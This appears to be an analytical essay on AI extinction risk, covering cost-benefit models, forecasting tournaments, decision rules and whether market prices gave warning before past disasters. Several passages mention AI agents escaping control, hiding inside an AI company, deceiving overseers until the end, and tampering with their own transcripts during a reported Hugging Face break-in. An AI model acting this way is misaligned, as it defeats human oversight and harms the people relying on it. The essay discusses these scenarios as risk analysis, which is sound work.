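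These percentages look too high for the inputs. In the baseline, eliminating the risk is worth 0.6 years' GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes half the risk, a benefit of only 0.3 years' GDP. The model seems to compare a benefit measured against one year's income with a cost that people pay for ten years. With both on the same scale, the best baseline spending would be zero, and 15.8% would be the answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%, while 8.3% would be the answer for a risk of 5%.

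Jones's conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is higher or safety measures are cheaper. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Early spending might also achieve much more per dollar than the model assumes. A programme costing 1% of GDP for ten years would come to about $8,500 per American. At $10 million a life, it would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. It is unclear whether any programme could do that, but this standard is much easier to meet than the model's baseline suggests.

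### How much risk is a boom worth?

Jones takes it as given that companies will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner ask whether a government acting in everyone's interest should let them. In their scenarios, an AI takes over the economy's main decisions. If its goals suit people and continue to suit them, growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. If not, humanity dies out, immediately or later.

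The table gives the highest chance of immediate extinction that such a government would accept in return for 30% annual growth, at a discount rate of 3%.

| σ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The answers differ so much because well-being has an upper limit whenever σ is above 1. People near that limit gain almost nothing from becoming richer, so an economic boom cannot make up for much risk. When σ equals 1, there is no limit, and enough wealth can justify a very large risk.

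The 0.28% figure also depends on how close people already are to the greatest possible well-being. Growiec and Prettner's published results fit a starting point at which people consume about 47,000 times the amount that makes life barely worth living. People today would then already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being. If they consumed only 100 times that minimum, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. A boom would still not be worth a 10% chance of extinction.

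Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. Even with σ equal to 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Such a large sacrifice can make sense because, when consumption grows by 30% a year, it is like delaying the boom by about seven years, although the first few years would be extremely hard.

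They compare these sums with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But 87.5% is the most that people should pay for a guarantee of safety, which nobody can provide. Setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, as in Jones's model.

### Pascal's mugging

The main objection to such calculations is that they could justify anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You are almost certain this is a lie, but if you give the threat even a one in a billion chance of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. If you still refuse, the stranger can name a larger number. Nordhaus's asteroid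 raises the same worry, and a critic of AI safety could say that talk of extinction works like the stranger's threat.

One way to keep tiny probabilities of extreme losses from dominating decisions is to limit how much any outcome can count. If only people alive today matter, and each life is worth $10 million, removing a one in a billion chance of extinction is worth one cent per American, or about $3.4 million for the whole country, so tiny probabilities justify only small budgets. But if everyone who might ever live counts, and each of ten thousand trillion future people is valued at the same $10 million, the same reduction in risk would be worth $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output.

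In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to this second kind of argument because it implies that governments should reduce the risk even when that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democracy could accept as policy. They still support spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies it. Counting only the present generation probably undervalues the future, but it means the case for AI safety doesn't depend on enormous imagined populations.

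Another answer is to ignore any probability below some threshold. People often do this, for instance when they leave the house without worrying about meteorites. It works badly as a strict rule because the result depends on how someone divides up the risk. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 365,000 per day, so someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 could ignore it every day for the whole decade. Weitzman also considers it arbitrary to treat small, uncertain probabilities as exactly zero. A 5% threshold would rule out most insurance because, as Quiggin notes, most insured risks are less likely than that in any given year.

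For AI, the best reply is that the claimed probabilities are not tiny. The researchers' median of 5% or 10% is far higher than most people's yearly chance of a house fire. Growiec and Prettner also list much lower estimates, including 0.38% from superforecasters and less than 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even without counting future people, at $10 million a life, eliminating a 0.38% risk would be worth $38,000 to each American, and eliminating a 0.01% risk would be worth $1,000.

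One donor or one safety rule might change the total risk by only one in a billion, and critics sometimes call this a mugging too. But one person's contribution to flood defences also has a tiny effect, and it can be sensible if many such contributions together make a flood much less likely. The comparison fails if the estimates of 5% or 10% are little better supported than the stranger's threat.

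## Estimating the probability of an extreme scenario

People who put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or 10% usually arrive at that figure by comparing AI with past events, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, or combining many people's estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all three methods fail. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such forecasting as an academic exercise but argue that governments should not act on the results. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it a justification.

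### Comparing AI with past events

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one in question. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past event is an obvious match for AI that surpasses humans, so Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The table shows the results for four of them over fifty years.

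| Reference class | Measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more capable new species | Share of other species that died out | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% to 59% | 2.3% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

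Freitas-Groff's overall range for human extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Much of that spread comes from choices of method. The 6.7% in the first row is an ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the same data is 0.5%, because it gives small values more influence.

The figures for inventions depend on an assumption. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids that answer with a common statistical device, which amounts to adding one imaginary invention and half an imaginary extinction to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is:

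0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives about 6% for 7 inventions and 0.6% for 81, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Even from the same history, someone who groups inventions into a few broad categories will therefore estimate a much higher risk than someone who counts them one by one.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. Freitas-Groff, who calls the exercise rough, also uses the figures more modestly, to show which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. People who think mainly about what humans did to other animals should be more worried, and a sceptic can then ask why AI would resemble a new species more than a new machine.

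In his 2023 reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the argument that an estimate should stay near zero when there is no good reference class. His example is an alien starship, 100 miles long, that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody has any record of earlier visits, but few people would conclude that the ship was harmless. Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for debates in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. He thinks people have to argue for a comparison before they can treat it as the default.

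The starship is frightening because its builders must be far more capable than humans, which is some evidence of danger. Cowen could reply that people are building AI and can test it as they go. That reply would be an argument about AI, which is what Alexander wanted from him. Deep uncertainty does not support Alexander's 33% estimate either.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith's six-step report lets people argue about each step separately. The simpler example below has five steps, with invented figures for two people. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

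| Step | Calmer person | More worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work | 60% | 90% |
| Some of it pursues goals that its makers did not intend | 50% | 75% |
| It gains enough access to do enormous harm | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 40% | 65% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 50% | 85% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

At each of the five steps, the worried person's estimate is only about 1.6 times the calmer person's, but these differences multiply to a factor of about ten.

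A third person who can't decide which of the two is right could average their figures at each step and then multiply, which gives 11%, or average their final answers, which gives 16.5%. The higher figure is correct if the doubt is about whose overall outlook is right, because someone who underestimates the risk at one step then probably underestimates it at the others.

Splitting a scenario into more steps can make a well-supported conclusion look doubtful. Many people hesitate to put any single step above 90%, and ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of only 35%. Multiplying the steps also gives the probability of only one path to extinction, and an estimate of extinction has to include the other paths.

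Extra detail lowers a scenario's probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI agents escape human control within ten years. If a fifth of escapes begin with agents hidden inside an AI company, and the agents recruit newer models in half of those cases, the full scenario has a probability of 1%. Many readers will still find it more believable than the bare statement that agents might escape. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

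Critics can make the opposite mistake. Someone who proves that the 1% story is impossible has removed only a tenth of the original risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept calculations from theory when the theory is good. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Models like Cotra's, which use the human brain as a guide, rest on much shakier assumptions and leave out loss of control.

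In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson defends the step-by-step method, arguing that each step has relevant precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly found that the fastest way was to delete it all. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. These precedents are good reasons not to put any step's probability near zero, but they help much less in choosing between 50% and 75%. Choices like that explain the difference between the calmer person's estimate of 3% and the worried person's 30%.

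### Combining many people's judgements

Individual errors can cancel out when researchers combine many forecasts, but the result depends on the method they use. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10%. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean. However, one extreme answer can change the mean greatly, so researchers often report the median.

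The Forecasting Research Institute ran an unusually thorough exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then debated within groups of their own kind, and finally joined mixed groups, where the two sides could try to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

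| Group | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Morris, writing with the institute, reports that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end of the debate as at the beginning. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found ordinary speculation, with almost no quantitative models. They conclude that the probability estimates mostly measure how much different groups worry about AI.

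According to Morris, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but exaggerate them when asked about them directly. A researcher who asks about extinction may therefore raise people's estimates just by asking.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records cannot show who is best at predicting rare disasters, because exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score on ordinary questions. They imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule.

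That figure is so high partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, and if every question was about an event with a probability below 1%, roughly 1,000. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Their other objection still holds, because someone who is good at judging the risk of plane crashes and floods may be bad at judging the risk from AI.

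Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a sensible rule for politics, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. One reader of their essay asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

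### Were the best short-run forecasters more worried?

The tournament also included short-run questions, so it offers a rare test of whether forecasters with the kind of accuracy Cowen asks for tend to hold a particular view of the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

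This was a limited test and could have missed a weak link between accuracy and worry. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a simple forecast of no change. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Still, the result weakens Cowen's case for using short-run accuracy to test people's views on catastrophe. The tournament gives no reason to trust the better short-run forecasters more than others about extinction, whether they are worried or calm.

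According to Morris, a more basic problem is that the experts and the superforecasters expected the same results on many of the short-run questions, although they disagreed strongly about the long-run dangers. The answers to those questions therefore could not show which group was right about those dangers. The institute now wants opponents to agree in advance on which results would change their minds.

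The groups did differ in accuracy on the AI questions, where both underestimated progress but the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmark tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. It would be reasonable to give the experts somewhat more weight on how fast AI improves, and perhaps to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction a little.

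Even if the groups agreed about the speed of progress, they might still disagree almost as much about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they expected it at different times. If the same is true of extinction, a better forecast of next year's models will resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement.

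### Newer figures, and the trouble with 20%

In the institute's 2026 survey, experts' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 1% under slow AI progress and 5% under rapid progress. These estimates are among the newest available. Many other recent figures on "AI risk" measure something other than the probability of catastrophe.

In September 2026, the Clark Center polled its finance experts about AI. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the recent alarm about extinction but turns to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in one industry. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) published some of the answers, including two that discuss the risk to the economy but do not estimate the chance of extinction. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed that the amount of money invested in AI probably put the wider economy at risk,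 but thought the expected benefits made the gamble very favourable. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he considers wars and financial crises that hit many industries at once more dangerous than one industry's bad bet.

In a Federal Reserve survey in November, 87% of respondents saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The 87% is a share of respondents, all of whom could have thought a crisis was unlikely, so it doesn't give the probability of one.

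Public opinion is similarly ambiguous. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may simply have been expressing dislike of AI.

Doubts about what people mean extend to prominent individuals. John Prideaux of The Economist, quoted by Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, complains that predicting a 20% or 30% chance of something awful is a good way to sound smart, because the estimate is high enough to seem serious but "small enough so that you probably won't be called on it". His example is Elon Musk, who told the magazine's editor-in-chief that the probability of AI wiping out humanity was 20%. Prideaux thinks anyone who truly believed this would be trying to stop data centres from being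 built.

Nobody can properly score a forecast of human extinction, because extinction can happen only once. A weather forecaster's 20% predictions can be checked over hundreds of days. If humanity survives, that will only slightly favour someone who said 2% over someone who said 20%, and if it does not, nobody will be left to compare them. This is true of low estimates too, so the superforecasters' 0.38% is just as hard to prove wrong.

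### Deciding without an agreed probability

Governments have to choose a policy even if the estimates never converge. Some decision rules let them compare the possible results without first agreeing on how likely each is. Suppose a country has three options. The table shows invented figures for how much its output would change over twenty years.

| Policy | If advanced AI is safe | If advanced AI is dangerous |
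|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | +100% | −90% |
| Safety tests before release | +90% | −40% |
| Long halt to development | +20% | +10% |

Under the maximin rule, the country chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Here that is the halt, whose worst outcome is a gain of 10%. But the rule would require the halt even if the chance of danger were one in a million, and the country would then almost certainly give up most of a doubling of its output without avoiding any danger.

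Tokson reports that many scholars of regulation think a precautionary approach like maximin can be justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can calculate precisely. This condition excludes the one-in-a-million case. However, deciding what counts as "nontrivial" requires at least a rough probability, so the rule does not avoid the dispute entirely. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. In the large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, a majority would meet that threshold under one wording of the question but not under another, where the median was 5%.

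Tokson's recommendation is also milder than maximin seems to require. A strict use of the rule in the example above leads to a halt, but he supports early laws such as California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the uncertain benefits of AI outweighed its uncertain harms.

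Maximin also gives no way to choose between options that could all end in extinction. A pandemic that AI could have prevented might wipe out a country that stopped AI. Cowen thinks AI will probably lower the total risk of extinction.

A less extreme rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a policy is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have been in the same circumstances. In the example, the maximum regret is 100 points without restrictions, 80 with a halt and 50 with safety tests, so the tests are the best choice under this rule. They also do best on average whenever the chance of danger is between about 17% and 58%. People who put that chance at 20% and 50% could therefore agree on the tests, but the two people in the five-step example, who put it at 3% and 30%, could not, because 3% is below this range.

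Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether or not AI is dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict in detail. Its examples include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that rivals can match the leading models within months, so such limits would need constant tightening and could fail after a single technical breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

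Most of these measures are sensible at almost any estimate of the risk, and the July break-in gives Narayanan and Kapoor's approach some support, since Hugging Face's defences detected the agents and shut them out. But the same incident counts against their expectation that developers would catch bad behaviour in low-stakes tests, because the agents did the damage during a test. They also admit that one group of resilience policies, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether to adopt those policies depends on how likely such an AI is, which is the question they hoped to avoid. Resilience is much more useful against disasters that leave survivors who can recover than against extinction.

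Governments can also postpone the hardest choices and prepare to make them quickly. *Radical Optionality*, an approach promoted by the Institute for Law & AI, assumes that there is a real possibility AI will transform the world within ten years, and that how it would do so is deeply uncertain. It concludes that governments should build the expertise and institutions to respond to many outcomes. This costs far less than a halt and does not require a precise estimate of the danger, but it works only if the danger becomes visible while there is still time to act.

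## Whether prices and costs give warning before a catastrophe

In Cowen's tests, too, steady prices and forecasts of low costs are reassuring only if most bad AI scenarios include a stage of visible, expensive trouble. Cowen expects such a stage, while the worried people in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* expect a very capable AI to deceive everyone until the end. Each year of calm markets should make them less worried if Cowen is right, but not if they are right.

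His premise holds only if something goes wrong before the catastrophe, people notice it, it costs enough to move a price or a yearly total, and all of this happens while there is still time to act. In the July break-in, something went wrong and people noticed, but the costs were small.

AI systems improve in steps, so a system that could deceive everyone will probably have weaker predecessors that tried and got caught. The July agents that tampered with their own transcripts fit that description. But if a company catches a weaker system and trains it until the misbehaviour stops, the training may have made the system honest or better at hiding, and the company's records could look the same either way.

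### What a calm period proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a calm period on someone's beliefs. The odds of danger are the probability that AI is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe, and calm changes them like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of calm if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of calm if AI is safe)

Suppose that AI is either dangerous, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, or safe, with no chance, and that the two cases differ in no other way. Five years without a catastrophe are certain if AI is safe and about 95% likely (0.99⁵) if it is dangerous. Someone who began with a 50% probability that AI is dangerous should therefore lower it to 49%. Even fifty such years would lower it only to 38%.

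Calm years are much stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous AI would probably have caused serious trouble before a catastrophe, such as an attack that cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose the chance of such trouble within five years is 80% if AI is dangerous and 20% if it is safe, because criminals might cause it anyway. Five calm years then multiply the odds of danger by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter. The table shows how five calm years change an initial 10% probability of danger under three estimates of the chance of trouble if AI is dangerous, keeping the chance if it is safe at 20%.

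| Chance of trouble within five years if AI is dangerous | Probability of danger after five calm years | Probability of danger if trouble appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |

The last row of the table covers people who expect a catastrophe to come as a complete surprise. They can ignore reassuring indicators only if they also ignore alarming ones, because anyone who would cite a large AI-driven attack as evidence of danger has to count the absence of such an attack as evidence of safety.

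Seeing a warning sign can change the odds of danger much more than not seeing it. Suppose a sign, such as an AI secretly copying itself out of a laboratory, has a 5% chance of appearing if AI is dangerous and a 0.1% chance if it is safe. Seeing it would multiply the odds of danger by 50, while not seeing it would lower them by only about 5%. So a person can be very alarmed by one incident even if earlier years without one had not reassured them much.

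Many people will be unsure whether a dangerous AI would give any warning. Suppose someone splits their 10% probability of danger equally between two kinds. With the first, the chance of visible trouble within five years is 80%. The second is concealed, so the chance stays at the ordinary 20%. Five calm years lower the total probability of danger to 6.5%, and the concealed kind accounts for four-fifths of that. Five more lower it only to 5.6%, and no amount of calm would bring it below about 5.3%. Cowen is right that calm should reassure this person, but most of the drop comes in the first five years.

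These results depend heavily on the 80%, which is invented. Past disasters offer some evidence about how often prices move in advance.

### Lithium shares and the Challenger explosion

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but his colleagues in physics were not allowed to tell him. He looked up the producers of the likely materials in a government yearbook, got their share prices from a stockbroker, and saw that shares in one of them, Lithium Corporation of America, had soared. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND soon told him to withdraw it.

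The memo is lost, but Newhard (2014) repeated the exercise in *The stock market speaks*, using the share prices of Lithium Corp. and of companies that produced beryllium, thallium and thorium. Lithium Corp. shares rose 73%, from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the United States first tested a bomb with lithium fuel. Over all of 1954 they gained 461%, while shares in the other three companies gained between 61% and 64%.

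Alchian's account does not fit these prices. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. They ended 1953 slightly below where they had started the year, and first passed $13 three weeks after the test. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, checked the last months of 1953 and found that Lithium Corp.'s gains became statistically significant in mid-November. The result is fragile, because it misses the usual 5% threshold if the period used to measure normal returns ends in June instead of July. Lithium Corp. also reported at the end of November that its revenue per share had grown eightfold in a year, so investors may simply have noticed that somebody was buying a lot of lithium.

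That was enough for Alchian's purpose, and it is a success for market prices. But the price gave information about a supplier's profits, and nobody could have learned from it that the bomb would explode with two and a half times the expected force and drop radioactive fallout on islanders, American servicemen and Japanese fishermen.

The stock market's reaction to the Challenger disaster is another well-known success. The space shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors through the day. Within 13 minutes there were so many orders to sell Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. Thiokol ended the day down 11.86%, while the other three fell by 2% to 3%. A presidential commission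 needed more than four months to conclude that the seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold.

Maloney and Mulherin calculate that Thiokol's greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company lost about $200 million in market value that day, close to their rough estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it. A separate study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors had singled out Thiokol within days.

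However, Thiokol's shares gave no warning. They rose by an average of 0.2% a day in the three months before the explosion, although NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year. On the morning of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. The people who knew about the danger evidently sold too few shares to affect the price, if they sold any.

### Bonds, mortgages and Covid

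Before 1914, investors had detailed scenarios of a great European war. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) quotes an 1885 Economist article predicting that war would drain gold from London, raise interest rates and probably bankrupt Russia. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25% to 50%. But *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson, 2006) reports that political events affected London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

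Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination on 28 June 1914 began the crisis that led to war. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, gives the weekly yields on government bonds, which rise when investors sell:

| Country | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
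| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, only Austrian bond yields had moved much. Shipping insurance became more expensive after Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum in late July, and panic followed within days. By 31 July the stock exchanges of continental Europe, London and New York had closed.

Investors were not necessarily foolish, because British bond prices could have reflected a small but serious fear of war without anyone being able to see it. If investors had thought there was a 5% chance of a great war and had accepted Bloch's estimate of the losses, the bonds should have been 1.25% to 2.5% cheaper. That would have raised a yield of 3.33% by only 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points, and yields had varied by 0.10 points since early June anyway.

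The case also weakens Cowen's argument that if AI risk never moves prices, the people worried about it must have failed to persuade anyone. Most commentators before 1914 agreed that a great war would be terrible for investors, but investors kept their holdings because they did not think one was about to happen.

Investors did better before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Hitler broke treaties in public, and many investors remembered their losses after 1914. The early fall in German bonds probably overstates investors' foresight, because Germany had already defaulted on some of its debts for reasons unrelated to war. Ferguson tentatively suggests that investors stop acting on the lessons of a world war after about 25 years.

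Prices before the 2008 financial crisis are harder to classify. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues reviewed what analysts at five large banks had written about subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records). In 2005 one bank described a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5% and investors in a typical package of these loans lost 17%, close to the 18.3% loss that market prices implied by late 2008. But the bank gave this scenario a probability of only 5%, so it added less than one percentage point to the expected loss. Although one bad outcome doesn't prove that the probability was too low, several banks had been similarly optimistic about house prices, and their data contained few periods of falling prices.

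House prices peaked in mid-2006, but the cost of insuring the riskier subprime securities stayed flat throughout 2006 and began to rise in early 2007. *The ABX* (Fender and Scheicher, 2008) reports prices for an index of this insurance. On 1 June 2007, the index for the lowest grade of securities, based on loans from late 2005, stood at 88% of its full value, and the index for the highest grade stood at 100%. By the end of June 2008, the index for the lowest grade had fallen to 9% and the index for the highest to 92%.

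This warning came too late for people who had taken out the loans in 2005 and 2006, but more than a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Someone who watched only the broad stock market would have missed it, because in October 2007 the Dow Jones index of large American companies was almost double its level five years earlier.

In early 2020, share prices reacted late to Covid even though the relevant facts were public. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, but the S&P 500 kept rising until 19 February, by which time China had reported more than 70,000 cases. The index then fell by about a third in less than five weeks, before most of the Americans who died of Covid had caught it. By August it had reached a new record, though most of those deaths were still to come. Investors were estimating companies' future profits, which governments and central banks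 were supporting. Anyone who used share prices to judge the danger to human life would have been too calm in February and again in August.

### When prices move early

| Event | Price | When it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1954 | Lithium Corp. shares | At least two months before |
| Challenger explosion, 1986 | Thiokol shares | Minutes afterwards |
| First World War | Most European government bonds | In the last week before |
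| Second World War | German bonds in London | More than six years before |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Insurance on risky mortgage securities | More than a year before Lehman failed |
| Covid, 2020 | S&P 500 | Four weeks after the Wuhan lockdown |

Prices moved early when the cause was already affecting somebody's income or debts. The American government was buying lithium before it tested the hydrogen bomb, and subprime borrowers were missing payments before any large bank failed. It also helped when the news affected one asset much more than others, because traders could buy or sell that asset without predicting the whole economy. Before the Second World War, investors could also draw on the recent example of the First.

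Prices moved late when the outcome depended on sudden decisions by a few people, as in July 1914, or when the people who knew about the danger did not trade on it, as at Thiokol. Prices also moved late in 2020, when investors had the facts but no recent experience of a pandemic that shut down rich countries.

These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember them for what happened next. A proper test would also count false alarms and the many crises that investors rightly ignored. German bonds fell heavily during the Korean War, when investors feared a third world war, and recovered when it did not come. Investors also rightly ignored several crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before 1914. We cannot estimate a percentage from six famous cases, but they suggest that 80% is too high for market prices. They fit the middle row of the earlier table better, where five calm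 years lower a 10% probability of danger to 6.5%.

Prices and costs would probably also give more warning in some AI scenarios than in others. If AI steadily made theft easier, victims would lose money and insurers would pay claims, so costs and premiums should rise early. If AI agents hid inside an AI company, a few engineers might know that something was wrong while customers and investors saw only good results, as at Thiokol. Traders might identify the responsible company within minutes of an accident, which would help assign blame but would be too late to prevent the accident.

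### Cowen's three updates

The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of visible trouble that Cowen expects. On Marginal Revolution, he weighed how early and dramatic it was against the apparent success of the defences and the lack of harm, and called the net effect indeterminate. It is indeterminate if these considerations are only listed, but a person can work it out by putting numbers on them.

Suppose that, before the escape, someone thought there was a 10% probability that AI is dangerous. They also thought an escape like this by mid-2026 was 60% likely if AI is dangerous and 20% likely if it is safe. The escape then triples the odds of danger. Suppose they also expected an early escape to do no serious harm 70% of the time if AI is dangerous and 95% of the time if it is safe. The harmless outcome then multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. Together, the two updates multiply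 the odds by 3 × 0.74 ≈ 2.2, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 20%.

Someone who also started at 10%, but was certain that an escape would happen whether or not AI was dangerous, would learn nothing from the escape itself. Only the harmless outcome would change their estimate, lowering it to about 7.6%. The same event can therefore reasonably worry one person and slightly reassure another. The attack surprised Cotra, who had good reason to become more worried. Toner wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and any developer who really had should have changed their mind much less.

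For the first person, the harmless outcome could cancel the effect of the escape only if more than two-thirds of early escapes in a dangerous world did serious harm. Few people expected that of agents looking for clues about a test, so Alexander was right that a mild first case is weak evidence about later ones.

How much the defences should reassure people depends on what stopped the agents. A harmless failure should lower concern if a safeguard worked and would probably also work against something worse, but it should raise concern if the outcome was harmless because of luck or the attackers' modest aims. Formal near-miss analysis is meant to measure this difference.

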